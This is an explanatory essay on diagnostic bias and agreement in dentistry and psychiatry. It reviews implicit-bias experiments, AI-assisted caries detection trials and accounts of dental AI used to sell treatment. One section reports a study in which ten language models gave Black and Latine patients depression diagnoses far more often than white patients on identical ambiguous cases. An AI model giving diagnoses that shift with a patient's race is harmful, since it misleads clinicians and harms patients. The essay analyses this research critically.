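Research on implicit bias in oral health is limited, according to CareQuest's *A Scoping Review of Students’ and Providers’ Perceptions*. In one experiment, *Unconscious Racial Bias May Affect Dentists Clinical Decisions on Tooth Restorability* (2019), 57 participants assessed a patient with a badly decayed molar. Everyone saw the same written case and X-ray, but the photograph showed either a Black or a white patient. According to the results on the ISRCTN trial registry, 25 of the 29 participants who saw the white patient (86%) recommended a root canal, which saves the tooth, compared with 17 of the 28 who saw the Black patient (61%).

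The difference is large, but it would not have been statistically significant by the same test if one fewer participant had recommended a root canal for the white patient. Only 28 of the participants were dental practitioners, and most of the rest were students. The experiment also tested treatment recommendations rather than diagnosis, because the decay was obvious in both versions.

The Swiss experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues varied social class by changing the test patient's clothes and accessories. On ordinary visits, dentists recommended unnecessary fillings significantly less often when he looked better off. The difference shrank when he said he had also uploaded his X-ray to a website for an opinion. Because the correct recommendation was known, the experiment shows that the recommendations for the poorer-looking patient were worse, not just different. This experiment and the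 root canal experiment both measured treatment recommendations, and neither varied the patient's insurance.

Researchers can't use a vignette test on dental software that receives only an X-ray, because there is no patient label to change. The software could still be less accurate for one group, for instance if the dentists who annotated its training images had missed more decay in that group. To find out, researchers would have to compare its sensitivity on teeth from different groups of patients, checking its results against microscopic examination or another standard that doesn't depend on dentists' readings.

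### Ten language models and an ambiguous eating disorder

In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models, a basic and a more advanced one from each of five families, on 1,152 short cases they wrote. Half the cases clearly described anorexia nervosa, and half were ambiguous because the signs could also point to depression. An introduction gave the patient's gender, race or ethnicity, age, social class, command of English and type of neighborhood, while the clinical text stayed the same. Each model had to name a single diagnosis.

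On the clear cases, the models almost always diagnosed anorexia, whoever the patient was. On the ambiguous ones, the diagnosis depended heavily on race and ethnicity ("Latine" is a gender-neutral form of Latino or Latina):

| Patient | Anorexia | Depression | Agreement between models (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25% | 25% | 0.41 |
| Black | 16% | 62% | 0.30 |
| Latine | 7% | 71% | 0.48 |
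| Asian | 46% | about 17% | 0.13 |

The study doesn't report the 17%, but it can be calculated from the overall rate and the rates for the other groups. The abstract describes Black patients as "over 6 times more likely" than white patients to receive a depression diagnosis, but that figure is an odds ratio. The diagnosis rate was about 2.5 times as high for Black patients as for white patients.

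All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in white ones. The odds ratio was smallest for the basic Llama model (2.69) and largest for the advanced Mistral one (11.72), so the more advanced models weren't reliably better. Noise can't explain gaps this large, because 97.5% of the diagnoses stayed the same when the researchers gave eight of the models 192 of the cases again with a slightly different randomness setting.

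The models only partly followed the stereotype of anorexia as an illness of affluent white girls. They diagnosed it less often in poorer patients, which fits the stereotype, but more often in men than in women, and most often in Asian patients.

The models never diagnosed depression in a white woman in 720 answers, which means they must have diagnosed it in about half of the white men. This result is strange enough to deserve checking. McCalla and colleagues report that the clinical text was identical, character for character, within each matched pair, but the cases are public, so other researchers could look for an accidental difference.

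The experiment shows that the label changed the diagnosis, but it doesn't show which diagnosis was right. In one of the ambiguous cases, the patient denies being preoccupied with food or weight, which fits anorexia poorly. The 46% rate for Asian patients is therefore no more correct than the 7% rate for Latine patients.

Agreement between the models was highest for Latine patients, even though their rate of depression diagnoses differed most from that of white patients. The models agreed because most of them shifted toward diagnosing depression, just as clinicians with a shared bias would. Judging by the published rates, two models picked at random gave the same diagnosis in about three-quarters of cases with Latine patients but fewer than half of cases with Asian patients.

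The low kappa for Asian patients means that their diagnosis would depend heavily on which model a clinic chose. It doesn't show that the models were less accurate for Asian patients, because the ambiguous cases had no correct answer. It also doesn't show that any single model was inconsistent, because kappa measured agreement between ten different models. McCalla and colleagues caution that low agreement isn't evidence of poor performance, but elsewhere they take the low kappa to mean that models lack stable, reliable representations of Asian patients, which goes further than their data support.

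Some of the disagreement was unrelated to the patient's group. The basic Claude model diagnosed anorexia in 46% of all the ambiguous cases and the advanced model in 13%, which looks like a difference in diagnostic threshold.

These results may not hold for current models, because even the advanced ones in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. The requirement to give only one diagnosis may also have exaggerated the gaps, since a model that slightly favored depression could not also mention anorexia. Other tests of medical language models have had mixed results on race, according to the systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*. McCalla and colleagues tested no clinicians, so their experiment can't show whether the models were more or less biased than people.

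### What a "less biased" claim needs

To show that a system is less biased than clinicians, researchers have to test both on the same cases. They also need either reference diagnoses that are free of the clinicians' bias or a design that doesn't require reference diagnoses. They should then compare how much the system's and the clinicians' answers change when the patient's group changes, because overall accuracy doesn't measure that.

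An early comparison of this kind, outside dentistry and psychiatry, shows how random variation can distort the results. In *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses*, Kim, Cai and colleagues (2023) compared two chatbots' answers to 19 published vignettes with those of clinicians in the original studies. In one heart case, 52% of clinicians recommended clot-dissolving treatment for a Black man and 48% for a white man, while one chatbot recommended it only for the white man. But the researchers kept only the chatbot's first answer to each version. Even with no bias, a chatbot that answered yes at random half the time would give different answers to the two versions half the time.

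Levkovich and Elyoseph (2023), in *Identifying depression and its determinants upon initiating treatment*, came closer to testing whether a system is less biased than clinicians. They gave ChatGPT written cases of depression in which the patient's sex and social class varied, and compared its recommendations with those of primary care physicians. BMJ Group (2023), the publisher, announced that ChatGPT worked "without gender or social class bias sometimes seen in doctor-patient relationship".

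The evidence on class favors ChatGPT. *Leveraging chatbots for enhanced decision-making* reports that ChatGPT's recommendations didn't differ significantly between blue-collar and white-collar patients. The physicians, from an earlier study, tended to add psychotherapy to medication for upper-class patients and to prescribe only medication for lower-class ones. But the announcement claims too much, because ChatGPT could still have a small bias that didn't reach statistical significance. The comparison also concerned treatment for depression, so it can't show whether ChatGPT or the physicians would diagnose patients differently by class.

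Among comparisons of diagnosis, *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* (Wislocki, Sami and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the evidence needed to call a system less biased than clinicians. Its vignettes were about obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and substance abuse, and some added a traumatic event that happened after the symptoms began. The correct diagnosis was built into each case, so the answer key didn't depend on the clinicians taking part. Post-traumatic stress disorder was not a correct diagnosis in any case. In the OCD case with a sexual assault, 46% of the clinicians correctly chose OCD, while 91% of the answers from four language models were correct. All of the models' errors on that case came from Llama 3.

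Wislocki and colleagues conclude that the models were generally less biased than clinicians. That is plausible, but their direct comparison covers only the vignettes with trauma. Bias is the change that trauma causes in a diagnosis, and clinicians might have made some of the same errors without it. Trauma also affected the models' ratings of how likely PTSD was. On a seven-point scale, they gave about 1 without trauma and 5 to 6 after a sexual assault, and clinicians gave similar ratings for the same assault cases.

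Each of the four models also answered every set of vignettes 20 times, which measures how consistent those models are, not how a wider range of models would perform. More importantly, a history of trauma, unlike a group label such as race, is clinical information that a clinician should consider, even though it didn't justify a PTSD diagnosis in these cases.

None of these studies makes the full comparison for race in psychiatric or dental diagnosis. The simplest way to make it in psychiatry would be to give the publicly available eating-disorder vignettes to clinicians, with each clinician seeing one version. With about 25 clinicians per version, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in depression diagnoses between Black and white patients as large as the models' gap. The same chance of detecting a gap of ten percentage points would require nearly 400 clinicians per version.

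## Whether AI assistance makes clinicians agree, and whether that is progress

AI assistance can make clinicians agree more with each other, agree more with the software, or be right more often. The first two can happen without the third. If two dentists record exactly what the software marks, they have a kappa of 1 with each other and with the software, even if half the marks are wrong. If many clinicians use the same software, their diagnoses may become more alike, but any bias in the software could reach all their patients.

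### When less noise means more error

Suppose several dentists count the decayed surfaces in one patient's mouth. Each count is off by a bias that all the dentists share, b, plus a personal error, e, that averages zero across dentists. The squared error is b² + 2be + e². The middle term averages zero, so

mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

where noise is the standard deviation of the dentists' counts.

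If dentists' lesion counts scatter around the true number with a standard deviation of 3, the mean squared error is 9. A tool that cuts the standard deviation to 1 but makes every dentist count two extra lesions lowers the error to 5 (2² + 1²). With four extra lesions instead of two, the error would rise to 17 (4² + 1²). The dentists agree equally well in both cases, so the two tools would look the same in a study that measured only agreement.

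Seeing more dentists helps much less when they share an error. This is the mean squared error for a patient who averages several dentists' counts:

| Dentists consulted | No tool | Tool that adds two lesions | Tool that adds four lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| Two | 4.5 | 4.5 | 16.5 |
| Three | 3 | 4.3 | 16.3 |

The tool that adds two lesions helps a patient who sees one dentist, makes no difference to a patient who sees two, and harms a patient who sees three.

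Patients of erratic dentists gain the most when dentists' diagnoses vary less. Patients whose dentists already counted lesions correctly are worse off, because they are now diagnosed with the extra lesions too. A shared error is at least easier to fix, since the company can adjust the software for everyone at once. But someone has to notice the error first, and that is harder when dentists all make the same mistake and so disagree less.

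Squared error is only a rough guide to harm. It equates missing two lesions with reporting two that aren't there, although a dentist may catch a missed early lesion at the next visit but can't undo a filling in a sound tooth.

### A tool that seems to have improved both

In *Multicentre Evaluation of AI-Assisted Caries Detection on Panoramic Radiographs Among Early-Career Dentists* (2026), Wu, Hou and colleagues had 12 dentists with up to three years' experience read 402 X-rays with and without AI software. The two sessions were four weeks apart, in random order. The average kappa between dentists rose from 0.61 without the software to 0.73 with it. Their sensitivity rose from 67% to 82%, while their specificity stayed at about 97%. A 2022 study by Li and colleagues found a similar rise in agreement about decay, from about 0.59 to just over 0.7, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence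 in Dental Treatment Planning and Diagnostic Decision‐Making*.

The weakest readers in the study by Wu and colleagues improved most. Individual dentists found between 38% and 81% of the decayed teeth without the software, and between 75% and 88% with it. The software alone found 79%, and nine of the twelve dentists did better than that with its help, so they weren't simply copying it.

Better accuracy could explain the whole rise in agreement. If the dentists' mistakes were independent, the reported gains in accuracy would raise kappa by 0.11 to 0.13, depending on whether the researchers calculated it per X-ray or per tooth. The actual rise was 0.12. But kappa was far higher than independent mistakes would produce, both with and without the software, so the dentists must often have departed from the answer key in the same way.

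As in the Pearl and VideaHealth filings, experts created that answer key from the same X-rays, so some of the dentists' shared "mistakes" may have been correct. Wu and colleagues also report that 57% of the X-rays that unaided dentists flagged showed decay, but their figures for sensitivity, specificity and prevalence imply about 74%. They had developed the software themselves, and their affiliations include a company, DeepCare.

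### Moving toward the machine

Clinicians who adopt a machine's answers should move toward its accuracy, whether that is higher or lower than their own. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* is consistent with this. Six students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists graded 369 tooth surfaces, first alone and then, at least four weeks later, with marks from the commercial program dentalXrai Pro. With the marks, their pattern of detections shifted toward the software's.

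With the software's help, only the students became significantly more accurate, as judged by the consensus of three other radiologists. The odds ratio for a more accurate grade was 1.21 for students, 1.10 for dentists and 0.87 for radiologists. Without help, the radiologists' weighted kappa with the consensus was 0.75 and the students' was 0.59. The software's was 0.67, so the students had something to gain from it and the radiologists didn't. The software's kappa may be too high, because it didn't grade the depth of decay itself, and one of the radiologists who had set the consensus graded its marks.

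All three groups reported more confidence with the software, including the radiologists, whose accuracy did not improve. Some of that increase may have come from practice, since the unaided session always came first.

Pul, Tichy and colleagues used a stronger answer key in *Impact of artificial intelligence assistance on diagnosing periapical radiolucencies*. Thirty dentists looked for dark areas at root tips on 50 panoramic X-rays, with dentalXrai Pro available for a random half. Two experts had established the correct answers from three-dimensional scans of the same patients, which reveal lesions that a flat X-ray can hide.

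The dentists raised false alarms on 4.3% of healthy teeth without the software and 2.0% with it. Their overall sensitivity stayed at 46%, but the 17 least experienced dentists found more of the lesions with the software (49%, up from 44%), while the seven most experienced found fewer (41%, down from 51%). Seven dentists are too few to be sure, but their patients may have been worse off with the software. The trial didn't measure agreement between dentists, so Pul and colleagues have little basis for suggesting that the software improves consistency. One of them co-founded the company that makes it, although they say the work was independent of the company.

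Clinicians can also agree with an AI system when it is wrong. *AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which 60 dental faculty members and 62 students looked for bone loss between the roots of teeth. Accuracy was 87.8% without AI, 84.0% with AI marks on the image and 84.4% with written AI recommendations, but the differences were not statistically significant. On some difficult cases, though, students who saw the marks were significantly more likely to agree with incorrect advice. Yesil concludes that students "blindly followed" the software, which overstates an effect on a few difficult cases.

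### Finding more decay or just marking more

Devlin, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *The ADEPT study*, randomly assigned 23 dentists to read 24 bitewings with or without AssistDent, software that points arrows at suspected enamel decay:

| | 11 dentists without AssistDent | 12 dentists with AssistDent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 44.3% | 75.8% |
| Specificity | 96.3% | 85.4% |
| Standard deviation of sensitivity between dentists | 10.1 points | 9.9 points |
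| Standard deviation of specificity between dentists | 2.9 points | 5.7 points |

Sensitivity rose by about 31 points and specificity fell by about 11, so false alarms on healthy surfaces roughly quadrupled. Most of the gain in sensitivity seems to come from dentists being more willing to mark decay. Under the bell-curve model from the comparison of Pearl's AI with dentists, unaided dentists would find about 72% of the lesions if they lowered their threshold until their specificity matched the aided dentists' 85.4%. AssistDent would then add only about four points of sensitivity. The model may not fit these dentists exactly, but the trial is much weaker evidence of better diagnosis than the jump in sensitivity suggests.

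The software didn't make the dentists more uniform either. Those who used it varied among themselves as much in sensitivity as the control group did, and about twice as much in specificity, perhaps because some accepted nearly every arrow and others deleted many.

The answer key may have favored AssistDent. It included any lesion that at least one expert on the panel had marked, and the software had been trained on the same panel's labels for other images. Three of the four researchers worked for the manufacturer.

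AssistDent's arrows were already on the screen when the dentists began, so accepting one took less effort than rejecting it. In *Statistical validation of a deep learning algorithm for dental anomaly detection* (Van Leemput, Keustermans and Mollemans, 2024), dentists could also leave the software's marks in place. With the software, the seven dentists' sensitivity across six kinds of dental problem rose from 61% to 86%, while their specificity fell from 94.5% to 92.7%. Each image was read by only one of the seven, so this company study can't show whether they agreed more.

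### After the software is switched off

Software might also teach people to read X-rays better, which would let them recognize its mistakes. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefit of training with AI lasts without it. They randomly assigned Saudi students to an hour of training with or without Pearl's Second Opinion software, and 79 completed tests before and after the training, all without the software.

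The 41 students who trained with AI correctly graded 30.0 of 60 surfaces before the training and 27.7 afterwards. The other 38 went from 28.8 to 27.4. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Alkattan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AI training made students more efficient, partly because the AI group finished the second test three minutes faster than the group without AI. But the AI group had already been 2.6 minutes faster on the first test, and both groups sped up by about four minutes. The researchers also note that the average grading error rose significantly only in the group without AI. But the two groups' errors rose by almost the same amount, 0.12 and 0.09 grades, and the difference was not significant.

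Even the answer key wasn't fully independent of the software, because when the six experts who wrote it disagreed, they looked at Second Opinion's marks before making their own final decision. A student who had learned to outline decay as the software does might have gained points on the surfaces where the experts had disagreed.

*Student Performance in Bitewing Caries Detection* (Nagyová, Blaňár and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 students who learned to detect caries from a six-minute lecture, 50 X-rays annotated by a dentist, or an AI application. All three groups made fewer errors afterwards. Sensitivity rose from 62% to 78% with the annotated X-rays and from 68% to 73% with the AI, but these gains did not differ significantly. Annotated X-rays may therefore teach students as well as the software.

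### Keeping the machine's answer hidden

Software can also identify cases that need a second look without showing anyone its answer. *AI-initiated second opinions* (Dascalu, Ramezanzade and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a dentist answer first while the software makes its own prediction. If the two match, the dentist's answer stands. If they differ, a second dentist decides without seeing the prediction.

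They tested this on 290 patients who had already had treatment for deep decay. The question was whether removing the decay had exposed the pulp, so the answer key came from what happened in the treatment. Twenty-five dental students predicted the outcome from X-rays, and the researchers simulated second opinions by randomly drawing another student's recorded answer. These are the average F1 scores, giving equal weight to exposed and unexposed pulps:

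| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| One student | 0.586 |
| Majority vote of three students | 0.608 |
| Hidden software with second opinions | 0.645 |
| Software alone | 0.71 |

Two of the three experienced dentists in the study scored just under 0.60. The students and the software disagreed on about 30% of readings, so the hidden method needed an average of 1.3 human opinions per case, compared with three for a majority vote.

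The software's answer effectively counts as a vote in Dascalu and colleagues' method, although they say the method relies solely on human predictions. There are only two possible answers, so when the first dentist and the software disagree, the second dentist must side with one of them. The final answer is therefore always the majority of the three. The method probably beat a vote of three students because the software was more accurate than a third student.

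Simply following the software would have scored even higher. The argument for hiding its answer is that independent opinions give more information than copied ones. If two dentists are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they are right on about 99% of the surfaces where they agree (0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01)). If both copy a machine that is right 90% of the time, they always agree but are right on only 90% of surfaces. Disagreement between independent opinions is also a useful sign that a case is difficult.

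Hiding the software's answer doesn't protect patients when the first dentist and the software make the same mistake, because nobody asks for a second opinion. This will happen often if the software was trained on diagnoses by similar dentists. A dentist who learns that the software triggered a second opinion on a yes-or-no question can also work out the software's answer. A clinic could reduce both problems by also sending a second dentist a random sample of the cases where the first dentist and the software agree.

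The simulation in which GPT-5.1 settled disagreements between psychiatric clinicians is almost the same vote in a different order, and it can't show whether AI assistance makes clinicians agree either. To test that, clinicians should interview each patient separately, with and without the model. If they both read the same AI summary of one interview, they could agree because they had missed the same symptom.

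### More findings and more treatment

Dentists may also follow software because their employers want them to. In 2026 the journalist Joanna Stern accused dental practices of using AI to sell unnecessary treatment. Landymore reports in *Dentists Are Using AI to Scare Patients Into Unnecessary Dental Work* that a dentist using Pearl's software told Stern she needed four sessions of gum treatment costing thousands of dollars. Several other dentists thought better home care could be enough, and she never had the treatment. People who worked in dental offices also told her that their bosses read the AI reports and asked why dentists hadn't treated what the software found.

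Landymore writes that the other dentists disagreed with the AI's analysis. Tanz, Pearl's chief executive, replied that they accepted its finding of plaque and disagreed only about how to treat it. In Stern's paraphrase, which falls somewhere between these accounts, the dentists could see what the AI was showing but thought "it's really not that bad."

In *Dentistry's Trust Problem*, Schuhmacher (2026), Pearl's director of clinical AI, conceded that the charge of upselling "may sometimes be true" but argued that dentists are responsible, because the software doesn't diagnose patients or recommend treatment. Dentists do make the final decision, but Pearl promises "24 percent more care to patients in need" on its website, as quoted by Landymore. A company that advertises extra treatment as a benefit shares some responsibility for whether patients need it.

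Accounts from one patient and some anonymous employees can't show how common the problem is, and dentists' treatment plans varied enormously before AI. But the pressure the employees describe would be one-sided. If managers question only the findings that dentists leave untreated, dentists have a reason to agree with the software even when they think it is wrong.

The effect on treatment probably depends on whether the software adds findings or removes them. Nagyová and colleagues report that in a 2021 trial of caries software by Mertens and colleagues, dentists chose more treatment, both invasive and noninvasive, when they used AI. In the trial by Pul and colleagues, where the software reduced false alarms, recommendations for invasive treatment fell from 29.0% to 26.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

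The extra decay that dentists mark with AI assistance may not be real, or may be real but not need a filling. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tooth surfaces have enamel decay. At the rates in the AssistDent trial, a dentist using the software would correctly mark about 38 of them instead of 22, but would also wrongly mark about 139 healthy surfaces instead of 35. Most of the 16 additional decayed surfaces wouldn't need a filling. The three radiologists who set the reference diagnoses for *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* recommended filling only 2 of 96 surfaces with enamel decay.

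Devlin and colleagues consider the risk from false alarms minimal as long as dentists follow guidelines and don't fill enamel lesions. But in the surveys Lundbeck's team reviewed, about 21% of practitioners said they would drill enamel decay between the teeth. If dentists drilled at 21% of the 120 extra marks, they would place about 25 extra fillings, 22 of them in healthy surfaces.
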